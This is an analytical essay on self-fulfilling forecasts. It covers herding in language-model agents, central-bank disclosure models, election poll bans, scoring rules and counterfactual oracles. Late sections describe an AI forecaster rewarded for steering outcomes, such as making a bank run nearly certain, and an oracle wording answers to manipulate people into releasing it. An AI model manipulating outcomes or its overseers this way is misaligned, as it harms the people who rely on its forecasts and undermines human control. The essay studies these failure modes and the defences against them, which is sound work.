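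When the price fully reflected those trades, following the private signal was always best. Language models did so in 61 per cent of their decisions and people in 46 per cent. In another version, the price adjusted too slowly, so following the crowd was sometimes more profitable. The models followed their signals 97 per cent of the time in that version, and people 51 per cent. The models never followed the crowd against their signals in either version. People did so in only about 5 or 6 per cent of their decisions, according to figures that Hansen and Lee presented in 2026, so most of the difference between people and models had other causes, such as people choosing not to trade.

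The models' explanations show that they acted independently partly because they failed to use available information. In one case, four traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. An agent considering what to do if it received a bad signal valued the asset at 30, which would have been correct without the earlier trades, and decided to sell. Given those trades, the asset was worth 83 on average, so the agent should have decided to buy. In the version with slow prices, such mistakes kept the average profit down to 3.8 lire, the experiment's currency. Agents that were told when following the crowd was profitable earned about 15.

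Those agents herded in 47 per cent of their decisions. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar advice, so the low rate of herding without that advice is a poor guide to how agents would behave in real use.

The models may have herded over songs and not over trades because each trader knew exactly how reliable its signal was and could work out a value from it, whereas a song title gives no such number. According to Hashemi and colleagues' summary of *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models conformed more when they were less certain of their own answer. This explanation is more likely than the market price moving against a crowd, because Hansen and Lee also ran a version with a fixed price, the standard set-up for an information cascade, and the models still followed their signals more than 99 per cent of the time. The two experiments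 also had no models in common, and groups of eight give a cascade little time to grow.

Forecasting questions have a correct answer, as the trading task does, but forecasters seldom know how reliable their evidence is, and on many platforms they see a running total of what others think. The song results are probably the better guide to how models would treat other people's forecasts on a question such as whether a government will fall this year. A trading program with its own tested valuation model is more like Hansen and Lee's agents.

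### Showing only the most prominent agents

Agents in a large network can't read everything, so a designer has to decide what each of them sees. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how this choice affects what the group comes to believe. They score each source by how much contact an agent has with it and how prominent it is in the network. They then raise the scores to the power 1/β, where β is the width of attention, and rescale them to add up to one. If three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top source gets 81 per cent of the attention at β = 0.3 and 39 per cent at β = 3.

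To measure the damage, they calculate how many equally weighted, independent opinions the group's average is worth. This number is 1 divided by the sum of q² over all agents, where q is the weight of each agent's original opinion in the final average. For example, if one agent out of 100 has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the average is worth about four independent opinions.

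Liu and colleagues prove that when attention is narrow enough and nearly everyone's top source is the same agent, a group of any size is equivalent to at most eight independent agents. With very wide attention, the group can be equivalent to as many independent agents as it has members, but only if contact goes both ways and every agent hears from the same number of others. The theorem covers a simplified model in which agents start with independent errors, so wide attention would not remove an error they all shared.

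They also tested groups of agents built mainly on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, 24 agents had to combine their different clues, but the most prominent agent was confidently wrong. The researchers controlled attention by choosing which peers each agent saw, so this was a test of partial hiding. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. When the misleading agent was removed, narrow attention no longer caused accuracy to collapse. This suggests that showing agents only the most prominent opinions can be worse than showing them many, which is a reason to avoid ranked lists.

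Another remedy keeps the network but gives a source less weight in each round if it drew more than its share of attention in the previous one. On the clue task, this raised accuracy from 10 to 61 per cent over the discussion. In a shorter game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy, accuracy rose only from 5 to 18 per cent.

### Forecasts made in sight of others

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate quantities both with and without seeing others' answers. Seeing the answers made the estimates more alike without making the crowd more accurate. Language models can react similarly. Hashemi and colleagues describe an experiment from *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* by Zhong and colleagues (2025), in which 100 agents rated a film in turn. Each agent saw the average of the earlier ratings,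 and the ratings stayed close to where they had started.

A running average can strongly favour whoever comes first. Suppose 100 forecasters have independent opinions, and each publishes a mixture of her own opinion and the average so far. If they all give the two equal weight, the first forecaster's opinion makes up 11 per cent of the final average instead of 1 per cent, and by Liu and colleagues' formula the group is equivalent to about 42 independent forecasters. If they give the average so far 80 per cent of the weight, the first opinion makes up 43 per cent of the final average and the group is equivalent to about five.

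The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by having a coordinator question each expert separately. The coordinator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons and asks for revised forecasts. The experts can still learn from one another, but nobody speaks first or knows which forecast came from the most senior person. Forecasts in later rounds are no longer independent, so the first-round answers are worth keeping.

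The forecasting platform Metaculus hides its community forecast for a period after a question opens. According to its *Scores FAQ*, as of January 2025, one type of score counts only the forecast a person has in place at a single moment. By default, this is when the community forecast is revealed. Nobody can raise this score by copying the community forecast, because it isn't visible before then.

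Metaculus also limits the influence of early forecasts when it combines them. Spiro explains that the community forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so an early forecast loses influence faster than it would in a plain average. No public data appear to show how much the hidden period itself improves accuracy. The community's good record is weak evidence that hiding forecasts helps, since its members are also skilled and practised. Metaculus could measure the effect by randomly varying the length of the hidden period across questions.

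### Keeping the first forecasters blind

Permanently hiding all of the other agents' choices would waste what people know. It would also deprive language models that do pay attention to others of useful guidance, though making models more resistant to bad influence has a similar drawback. According to Hashemi and colleagues, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested ways of increasing this resistance on 23 models, and most of these methods also made the models less willing to accept correct answers from others.

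Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, analysed a compromise in which the first few people choose without seeing each other's choices and everyone after them sees what they chose. The opening example, in which clues are right 70 per cent of the time, shows why this can work. The table gives approximate results for 100 people.

| People who choose blind | Chance of a wrong cascade | Average number of wrong choices |
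|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 6% | 9 |
| 20 | 2% | 8 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 15 |
| 100 | no cascade | 30 |

The best number of blind choices here is around 16. Beyond that, extra blind choices do more harm than they prevent. A larger crowd would justify a longer blind period, because more people would benefit from it. The same approach works for running averages. If 100 forecasters give the average 80 per cent of the weight in their forecasts, hiding it from the first 20 makes the group equivalent to about 36 independent forecasters instead of about five.

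People who choose without seeing others' choices help later people do better, but are themselves wrong 30 per cent of the time. With software agents, an operator can avoid many of these errors by asking each agent for a private forecast before showing it the others' forecasts and letting it act. Collecting the forecasts first still delays action, which matters when the news is urgent, as it is for depositors in a failing bank.

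A blind period also does not remove errors that agents share from the start. If later agents see 20 matching forecasts and know that nobody copied, they may trust those forecasts far more than they should.

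## Delayed and partial release of forecasts: central banks and election polls

A central bank or polling firm can withhold a forecast from part of its audience, or delay it until nobody can act on it. Informing a share q of depositors lowers the feedback strength from g to qg, so informing half of them halves it. For the bank with g = 1.2, the run stops reinforcing itself once q is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

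But stability alone doesn't prevent a full bank run. At q = 0.8, the feedback strength is 0.96, which multiplies the original surprise of 5 points by 25. The fixed point is then 130 per cent of deposits, so all depositors still withdraw. Keeping withdrawals to at most 20 per cent requires a q of about 0.56 or less.

The calculation also assumes that people who aren't told the forecast neither hear about it from others nor copy those who have seen it. If the bank's forecasters tell half the depositors and more than two-thirds of the rest hear about it from friends, q is back above 0.83.

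A short delay can make swings worse, as it does with traffic reports. A delay removes the feedback only if it lasts until the forecast is no longer useful, and a delay that long makes q zero in practice.

### Why people give a public forecast too much weight

The best-known argument for withholding a forecast does not require panic or irrationality. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to be close both to the truth and to one another. An investor, for example, wants to know what a share is worth but also what other investors will pay for it. Each person has private information, x, and everyone sees the same public forecast, m. Both contain independent errors. If r is the weight people place on matching others, each person's best action is

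action = (1 − r) × her estimate of the truth + r × her estimate of the average action

Suppose m is 10, her own information says 20, and the two are equally reliable. Her best estimate of the truth is 15. But she knows that everyone else has also seen the 10, so she expects their average estimate to be 12.5. She expects them to make the same calculation about each other, which gives 11.25, and so on towards 10. The more she cares about matching others, the more these later steps matter.

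Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β the precision of each person's private information, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Morris and Shin proved that the only equilibrium is

action = [αm + (1 − r)βx] / [α + (1 − r)β]

With equal precision and r = 0.75, she gives the public forecast a weight of 0.8 and chooses 12. Someone who cared only about the truth would give it a weight of 0.5.

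Private errors cancel across many people, but an error in the public forecast does not, so the extra weight makes the average action less accurate. Morris and Shin judge the result by the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth. They leave out the benefit of matching others because in their model it is a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss. By this measure, a slightly more precise public forecast does harm if

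α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

Extra precision can hurt only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.75, it hurts only if the public forecast is less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private information.

The model has one round, and the average action never moves further than the forecast does, so it describes how a shared error gets passed on but not how a run accelerates. Morris and Shin give the practical example of Australia, which switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile. If the monthly errors are independent, averaging three months cuts their variance by two-thirds, but traders have to wait longer to learn about a real change.

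### How often would silence be better?

Svensson (2006), in a comment on *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics and argued that it supports openness. The threshold is at most one-eighth. At r = 0.625 or 0.875, a public forecast falls below it only if the forecast is less than about one-eleventh as precise as private information. Central banks spend far more on analysing the economy than any single investor, and Svensson cites evidence from Romer and Romer that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than commercial ones. He thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank's forecast would contain eight times as much noise as one person's private information.

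Svensson's threshold applies to small improvements in a forecast that is already public. When the choice is whether to publish at all, silence is better if α/β is below 2r − 1, which is 0.5 at r = 0.75. Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that this limit approaches 1 as r does. At r = 0.9, a forecast must be at least 80 per cent as precise as private information for publishing it to be better than silence. A central bank might not reach that precision on a subject it knows little about, such as the right level of share prices.

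They also dropped the assumption that private errors are independent. In their example, two people's private information shares an error, perhaps because both believe the same flawed conventional wisdom. The central bank has one source contaminated by the same error and one clean source. Its most accurate forecast combines the two, but publishing that forecast can leave people further from the truth than publishing the clean source alone. With r = 0.5 and equally noisy sources, the average squared error is 0.39 with the combined forecast and 0.35 with the clean source. Without any public forecast it would be 0.5, so the example supports choosing carefully what to publish, not withholding forecasts altogether.

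Morris and colleagues also worried about a problem closer to a stampede. Central banks learn about the economy partly from market prices, but the more strongly they influence market expectations, the more those prices merely reflect the banks' own views. Suppose a central bank starts with a forecast that is 10 points too high and then publishes the average action as its next forecast, while people receive fresh private information each round. The error falls below 1 point after four rounds if people give the forecast a weight of 0.5, and after eleven rounds if they give it a weight of 0.8.

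Other economists changed the model and reached different conclusions. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act on the economy as well as make announcements, and found that this considerably strengthened the case against disclosure. Hellwig studied firms that set prices and found that public announcements always help, because they bring the firms' prices closer together. The disagreement is largely about whether society gains when people match one another. It probably does when firms set prices for similar goods, but depositors who all withdraw their money ruin the bank.

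### Telling only some people

Withholding a poor forecast wastes whatever information it contains. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, proposed publishing it as precisely as possible but only to part of the audience. The people who see it know that others have not, so it tells them less about what others will do, and they give it less weight. The best share to inform is

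q = (α + β)/(3rβ)

or everyone, if this comes to more than 1. Since r cannot exceed 1, everyone should see any forecast that is at least twice as precise as private information.

The next table applies their formulas at r = 0.75. The error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it would be 1 if people had only their private information.

| Precision of forecast relative to private information | Error if everyone sees it | Best share to inform | Error at that share |
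|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 50% | 0.96 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 56% | 0.92 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 89% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 100% | 0.41 |

Partial release prevents most of the damage from a very poor forecast, but so would withholding the forecast entirely. Its advantage over both full release and withholding is largest at a relative precision of one-half, where it cuts the error by a sixth. When the forecast is as good as private information, the gain almost disappears, and lowering everyone else's error to about 0.63 means that the people left out have an error of 1 instead of 0.68.

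In a column titled *Can central banks talk too much*, Cornand and Heinemann list ways a central bank could reach only part of its audience. It could give information to selected newspapers, mention it in a speech that few people will follow, publish it at irregular times or put it somewhere obscure on its website. Some statistical offices already charge high prices for data. Cornand and Heinemann accept that central banks are accountable to the public and cannot withhold the most important information from part of it.

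Leaks may be less of a problem than they seem. In the 2006 draft of their paper, Cornand and Heinemann note that an investor who passes on a forecast gives up an advantage over her competitors. In their simulations, she gained from spreading it to more than the best share of investors only if several conditions held, including that her private information was more precise than the forecast and happened to be far from it. No investor would want to tell everybody. Her trades could still reveal something about the forecast, because they move prices that others can see. Cornand and Heinemann reply that by the time prices have fully adjusted, the chance to profit has passed. This answer is reasonable for a single announcement but less so for a bank run, where people can still act on what they infer from the queue.

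### What people did in the laboratory

If people overreact less than the theory predicts, there is less reason to withhold information from them. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested this with 288 participants in Strasbourg, mostly students. In each round, two participants each chose a number after seeing a shared signal and their own private signal. All the signals were equally precise. Cornand and Heinemann varied how much the payoff depended on matching the other person's choice.

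When only the truth mattered, people gave the shared signal a weight of about 0.5, as they should. At r = 0.25 the weight was between 0.51 and 0.52, below the predicted 0.57. At r = 0.5 it ranged from 0.52 to 0.59 across sets of sessions, below the predicted 0.67. The weight did not move towards the prediction with practice. Even when only matching counted, so that people could have ignored their private signals completely, the weight reached only about 0.8.

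People behaved roughly as if they thought only one or two steps ahead about what others would do. Cornand and Heinemann calculated that if everyone reasons this way, a more precise public forecast always helps in Morris and Shin's model. Informing only some people can still be best, but not when the forecast is more precise than private information. In the abstract of the published version, Cornand and Heinemann (2013) attribute the weaker reaction to people underestimating how much a public signal reveals about others' beliefs.

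Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012) later tested partial release directly in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, an experiment with 126 people in groups of seven and r = 0.85. In most groups, the shared signal was as precise as each private signal. When all seven people saw the shared signal, they gave it an average weight of 0.68, below the predicted 0.87. When only five saw it, the average weight across the group fell to 0.48, close to the predicted 0.50.

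This result supports the theory less than it appears to, because the five informed people barely changed their behaviour. Their weight was 0.67, compared with 0.68 when everyone was informed, although the theory predicted a drop from 0.87 to 0.70. Almost all of the reduction came from the two uninformed people, whom the experiment required to play their private signal. They could not copy the others either, so the experiment does not show how well partial release works when people can watch each other.

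A lower weight also doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the truth. The average weights allow a rough calculation, again with an error of 1 for private information alone. In theory, telling five people instead of seven should have lowered the error from about 0.77 to 0.70. With the weights people actually used, it rose from 0.57 to 0.69. The participants overreacted so little that withholding the signal from some of them lost more accuracy than it gained. In the six groups with a less precise shared signal, partial release did reduce the error, from about 1.31 to 1.13, but releasing nothing would have reduced it further, to 1.

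The uninformed players also did badly in the game. In the groups with equally precise signals, they lost an average of 75 points a round, while the informed players earned 270. When all seven saw the signal, everyone earned about 306. These payoffs included a reward for matching others, which Morris and Shin's measure ignores, but an investor would still gain or lose that money.

Baeriswyl and Cornand therefore prefer to tell everyone something slightly ambiguous. In their third treatment, each person saw the shared signal with a different random error added, and the average weight was 0.50, about the same as under partial release. They proved that the two methods are equivalent in theory if the added errors have the right size. The errors must differ from person to person, because a shared error only makes the public forecast less accurate. A vague speech may have this effect if listeners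 interpret it differently, but not if they discuss it or read the same newspaper's interpretation. According to the abstract of the published paper (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2014), which is more cautious than the draft, both methods reduced overreaction by less than the theory predicts.

### The Federal Reserve's five-year delay

Before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, the Federal Reserve's staff prepare detailed economic forecasts, which the Fed publishes about five years later. The delay prevents a stampede because the forecasts are useless to traders by then. A much shorter delay would also work, since a forecast of next year's inflation is of little use to a trader after two years.

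The five-year length makes more sense as a way to protect frank discussion, which is how the Fed has usually defended keeping its internal records secret. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1979, the committee did defend a delay in releasing its policy instructions partly on the grounds that markets might react too sharply to immediate publication. But those instructions were decisions, not staff forecasts, so the case does not show that anyone chose the five-year delay to calm markets.

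Morris and Shin's model gives little support for such a delay if the staff forecasts are as accurate as Svensson believed. In the model, publishing a forecast that is more precise than private information is always better than withholding it, however much people want to match each other. But the model leaves out other drawbacks of publication. Staff who expect markets to read their forecasts next week might avoid predicting a recession, and policymakers would then get worse advice.

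### Polls before and during a vote

Several countries forbid publishing opinion polls shortly before an election. Italy's ban covers the last 15 days, Spain's the last five, and France's the day before the vote and polling day itself. After seeing a poll, some voters back the expected winner, which makes g positive, while others stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win, which makes it negative. If both happen, the effects can cancel in the result even though the poll changed turnout.

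A change in France's voting schedule provided an unusual chance to measure these effects. French territories in the Americas are several hours behind the mainland but used to vote on the same Sunday. When French television announced the projected result at 8 p.m. in Paris, it was early afternoon in Martinique and Guadeloupe, and people there could still vote. A reform moved voting in these territories to Saturday, so everyone there now votes before the result is known.

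*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) used this change to estimate the effect of the early news. Knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who still voted more likely to choose the expected winner. The effect on the remaining voters must have been larger than the average suggests, because people who had voted in the morning could not react.

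This is stronger evidence than a comparison of countries with and without poll bans, because the same territories voted under both arrangements. However, the reform also moved voting to a Saturday, which may have made it easier or harder for some people to vote. More importantly, an exit poll that all but settles the result leaves people little reason to vote, whereas an ordinary poll a week earlier might encourage them to vote if it shows a close race. The 11-point difference is therefore weak evidence of what Italy's 15-day ban achieves.

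Parties, banks and investment funds can still pay for private polls when publication is banned, so in practice the ban is a partial release to those who can afford them. The people excluded are mostly ordinary voters, whereas in Cornand and Heinemann's model the excluded group is random. Investors with a private poll can trade on it against people who have none.

Leaks are also common. Belgian and Swiss news sites have published estimates of French results before the last polling stations closed, and people in France could read them online. Such a leak can be worse than open publication if it replaces several polls, whose independent errors partly cancel, with one number of uncertain origin. A rumour that many people hear and few can check is similar to the forecast in the top row of the table, which has very low precision and does more harm when everyone sees it than releasing no forecast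 would.

How much an embargo harms voters depends on how they would have used the information. Withholding exit polls until voting ends does them little harm, because they can choose a candidate without knowing how others have already voted. A ban on opinion polls in the last two weeks before the vote takes away information that many of them use. A voter whose favourite is in fourth place may prefer to support the leading candidate she dislikes least, and without recent polls she has to guess who the leading candidates are.

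## Scoring forecasts on what would have happened without them

A publisher can change what the forecaster is paid for instead of hiding the forecast from its audience. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting her true beliefs. One such rule penalizes her by the Brier score, or squared error. Suppose she thinks a bank has a 70 per cent chance of suffering a run. If she reports 70 per cent, her penalty is 0.09 if the run happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected penalty is 0.21. Reporting either 50 or 90 per cent would raise it to 0.25.

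In general, if she reports p and the true chance is q,

average penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

An honest forecast makes the first part zero. The second part, q(1 − q), reflects how unpredictable the event is, which a weather forecaster cannot control. It is 0.25 when q is one half and zero when the event is certain or impossible.

Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that developers train large language models on an equivalent measure, so the weaknesses of scoring rules matter for software as well as for people.

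### Why exaggeration pays

A forecaster whose forecast changes the event's probability, q, can lower q(1 − q) by pushing q towards 0 or 1. In the coin example from *Performative Prediction*, the exaggerated forecast of 70 per cent has a lower average squared error (0.2300) than the honest forecast of about 63 per cent (0.2322).

The forecaster can almost always make a tiny gain of this kind. If she moves her report a small distance d away from the fixed point, the penalty for inaccuracy is proportional to d², while the change in q(1 − q) is proportional to d. For a small enough d, the gain in predictability is therefore larger than the penalty. The exceptions are a forecast with no influence and an event whose chance is exactly one half.

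Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which only an honest report maximizes the expected score when forecasts don't influence outcomes. For each rule, they construct a case with weak feedback and a single fixed point in which some other report scores higher. They also show that such cases are typical. If the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that the highest-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, excluding reports that assign zero probability to some outcome.

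Their example is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. After a forecast of p, the chance of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent have the same average penalty, 0.09, so the Brier score does not favour the 10 per cent forecast, even though it makes a run much less likely. Announcing that a run is certain scores better than either, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6 per cent and lowers the average penalty to 0.054, the lowest possible. Under the logarithmic score, which sets no limit on the penalty for a wrong claim of certainty, the best forecast is about 97 per cent. A newspaper that pays for accuracy could therefore make a run nearly certain, when a forecast of 10 per cent would have kept the chance at 10 per cent.

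### How large the error can get

Oesterheld and colleagues also derive upper limits on the error. For the Brier score and an event that either happens or doesn't, the gap between the best-paid report and the true chance is at most

g × (distance of the report from 50 per cent)

where g is the largest feedback strength in either direction. For the coin, g is 0.25 and the report of 70 per cent is 20 points from the middle, which gives a limit of 5 points. The true chance is 65 per cent, so the error is exactly as large as the limit allows.

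Stronger feedback gives the forecaster an incentive to report extremes. If the event's chance changes linearly with her forecast and g is at least 0.5, her best report is 0 or 100 per cent, except in special cases where several reports tie. For example, with g = 0.5 and a fixed point of 55 per cent, she reports 100 per cent, and the event then happens 77.5 per cent of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random relations between forecasts and outcomes for questions with five possible outcomes. On average, the distance between the highest-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The upper limit based on feedback strength alone was usually far higher than the actual distance. But the random relations were not estimates of how strongly any real forecast affects its readers, so the average is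 weak evidence of how much a central bank or polling firm would exaggerate.

A better scoring rule can shrink the error if the question has only two outcomes and the designer knows an upper limit on g. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability p. If the stakes grow in proportion to e^(Kp), the error is at most g/K, so the designer can make it as small as they like by raising K. Keeping the error within 1 percentage point at g = 0.5 requires a K of 50. The same small misreport then loses the forecaster over 4,000 times as much score near 67 per cent as near 50 per cent. A human forecaster would have little reason to care about questions where the probability is near 50 per cent, and software trained this way might learn to answer them badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has very uneven stakes.

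Even then, the rule affects which fixed point the forecaster chooses. In the newspaper example, stakes that rise with the reported chance of a run favour a forecast close to 90 per cent, while stakes that fall with it favour one close to 10 per cent. Both forecasts would be nearly honest, so a designer who wants to protect the bank has to choose a rule that favours the lower one.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when feedback is weak, the smallest error a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to g. A designer who replaces "Will there be a run?" with "Will the bank survive, be taken over or close?" can therefore no longer guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

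### Honest forecasts can be useless

Other training methods do lead to fixed points. Like repeated retraining, they treat the outcome as given when adjusting the forecast, so the forecaster never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would cause. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but a forecast can match the outcome it causes and still have little value.

Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. The proof uses an event whose chance is always 1 percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and 1 point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it is right on average, and her forecasts pass every statistical test that doesn't depend on telling two almost identical forecasts apart. Yet her average squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast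 could produce here, while a constant forecast of 0 would have had an error of 0.01.

A constant forecast of 100 would also have had an error of 0.01. If the event is a bank run, one of these forecasts protects the bank and the other destroys it, but neither calibration nor squared error distinguishes between them. The publisher needs another standard, and an obvious candidate is what would have happened without the forecast.

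### Paying a salary and auditing the forecaster

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, defines the correct report as the event's probability before anyone hears the forecast, and asks whether audits can make an expert report it. An auditor might, for example, check a financial institution's documents for a misreported key figure. The expert's chance of failing the audit rises with the square of the gap between the expert's report and the correct one, and an expert who fails is fined.

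Adding audits to a proper scoring rule reduces manipulation but does not eliminate it. Suppose the right answer is 60 per cent, g is 0.25 and the expert is scored by the Brier penalty. Without audits, Chan's formula gives 65 per cent as her best report. If the fine for failing an audit is twice the largest possible Brier penalty, and the chance of failing equals the squared gap between her report and the right answer, her best report falls to 61 per cent. Larger fines bring it closer to 60, but no finite fine makes honesty her best option unless the right answer is 0, 50 or 100 per cent, again because a very small deviation from honesty adds almost nothing to her expected fine.

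Which way experts misreport depends on how people react. Chan also analyses an election in which a confident forecast makes the result closer, because supporters of the likely winner stay home. In that case, experts understate a strong candidate's chances, since sounding too sure would make the result harder to predict.

Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule and paying the expert a fixed salary while keeping the audits. Steering the outcome then earns her nothing, and the honest report minimises her expected fine. But the salary gives her little reason to work hard on the forecast, and the auditor must have some idea of the right answer. If 60 and 75 per cent look equally plausible from the documents, the auditor can't tell them apart. Chan adds that it's unclear how to fine an algorithm.

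### Paying only for forecasts that nobody saw

A publisher who sometimes withholds the forecast can directly observe what happens without it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed such a scheme for an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They worried that a very capable oracle might word its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. The same scheme removes a forecaster's incentive to cause a bank run by predicting one.

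The forecaster submits her forecast. A random draw then makes the round silent with a small probability, such as 5 per cent. In a silent round nobody reads the forecast, and once the outcome is known, an automated system pays her according to a proper scoring rule. In every other round the publisher releases the forecast and she earns nothing, however accurate it is.

Because her pay depends only on silent rounds, her best report is the outcome she expects when nobody reads it. Her report cannot change that outcome, so the usual argument for honesty applies again. A system with this incentive is usually called a *counterfactual oracle*. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the scheme as a causal diagram. The world in which people read the answer does not affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence that world.

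In the bank example with g = 0.5, customers withdraw 10 per cent of deposits in a silent round, so the forecaster reports 10. When the publisher releases this forecast, withdrawals reach 12.5 per cent, and a newspaper checking her record would say she was 2.5 points too low. Correcting this "mistake" round after round would take withdrawals to the fixed point of 15, and the scheme works because she has no reason to make the correction.

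The benefit is larger when feedback is stronger. At g = 0.9, repeatedly correcting the forecast would raise withdrawals to 55 per cent, while a constant forecast of 10 per cent keeps them at 14.5 per cent. She doesn't need to know g, because it doesn't affect withdrawals in silent rounds. But the scheme does not prevent the first reaction, because depositors had expected 5 per cent and some still leave when they learn that the figure is 10.

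The draw has to come after she submits the forecast. If she could tell in advance which rounds would be silent, she could be careful in those and publish anything she liked in the rest. The penalty also needs to be larger. If it is $100 times the squared error, a misreport of 10 percentage points costs her $1 in a silent round, but only 5 cents on average if one round in 20 is silent. Multiplying the penalty by 20 restores the incentive. Even then, a forecaster who has bet on the bank's failure might gain more from a false alarm than she would lose in penalties.

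### A test with 26 imaginary companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme in a small simulation, in which a simple neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 in silent rounds. In published rounds, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6.

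The network learned only from silent rounds, and its error in those rounds fell to zero. Its error in published rounds did not, because a company earns 30 per cent more than predicted when the publisher releases a correct prediction of its silent profit. If the network had instead retrained on published rounds until its predictions came true, it would have predicted 10.5 for the company whose silent profit was 6, and the company would have earned 10.5.

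In the simulation, a forecaster trained on silent rounds learned the counterfactual outcome, but this result follows almost directly from the set-up. The network could not plan, had no stake in the companies and faced the same 26 questions repeatedly, while people's reactions followed a fixed formula. The test therefore doesn't show how well the scheme would work with professional forecasters, or with capable AI systems answering questions that never repeat.

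### Three forecasters need one draw

Silencing one forecaster does not show what would have happened without forecasts if others keep publishing. Suppose three forecasters cover the same bank, and independent draws silence each of them in 5 per cent of rounds. When the first is silent, at least one of the others publishes 99.75 per cent of the time. All three are silent together in one round in 8,000 on average (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

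The first forecaster is therefore paid for predicting what depositors will do after reading her rivals, and so are her rivals. If depositors react to one or two forecasts as strongly as to three, then at g = 0.5 all three forecasts settle at about 14.98 per cent, almost the fixed point of 15, even though each forecaster is paid only for forecasts that nobody saw. At g = 1.2 the forecasts run away just as they would under ordinary scoring. The result is milder if each forecaster accounts for a third of the feedback, because silencing one then weakens it. In that case, the forecasts settle at about 12.3 per cent at g = 0.5.

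A single draw that silences all three solves this. One round in 20 is then completely silent, and all three report 10. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post about the scheme, described the same problem with oracles that predict the stock market. If several groups each built one without a shared source of random numbers, the oracles would learn from one another's influence.

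Armstrong and O'Rourke give a related warning that users must not ask a second oracle the same question after a silent round. If the first oracle anticipates this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends on exactly which counterfactual it predicts and on how several oracles interact. The outcome is b only if every forecaster is silent, not just the one being scored.

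A forecasting platform could easily make one draw for all its members. Competing newspapers or investment funds would have to agree on one, and a popular outsider who published every time would still affect the silent rounds. Trading programs influence prices by acting on their forecasts rather than publishing them, so a silent round would require all of them to stop trading on their forecasts at the same time, which few owners would accept.

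### Objections to silent rounds

Silent rounds provide little data. If one round in 20 is silent, 1,000 forecasts produce only 50 scores. If scores typically vary by 0.2 from one question to the next, the average of those 50 is uncertain by about 0.03, which may be more than the difference between a good forecaster and a mediocre one. The shortage of data is worse for rare events. If one question in 500 concerns a bank in serious trouble, only about one forecast in 10,000 will be about such a bank and fall in a silent round.

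Christiano replies in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that developers of AI systems already have good reasons to keep collecting training data while a system is in use, since old data become less relevant. Choosing the training cases at random, after the system has answered, ensures that they resemble all the others. This works well for a system that handles thousands of similar questions a day. It helps much less for a central bank that publishes four forecasts a year, because a rate of one in 20 would give it only one silent round every five years.

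Many readers also need to know what will actually happen. *Contest*, a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, concedes that the answers may mean little to people because they describe a hypothetical world. A depositor deciding whether to queue wants to know whether the bank will survive the news she has just read. A manager preparing cash for withdrawals needs to plan for 12.5 per cent, not 10. He can make this adjustment privately if he has an estimate of g, but publishing the adjusted figure would start the corrections again.

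For warnings, though, people usually want to know the counterfactual outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of future risks ought to be self-negating. If a forecast says that a dam will fail unless someone repairs it, and engineers then repair it, the forecast has served its purpose.

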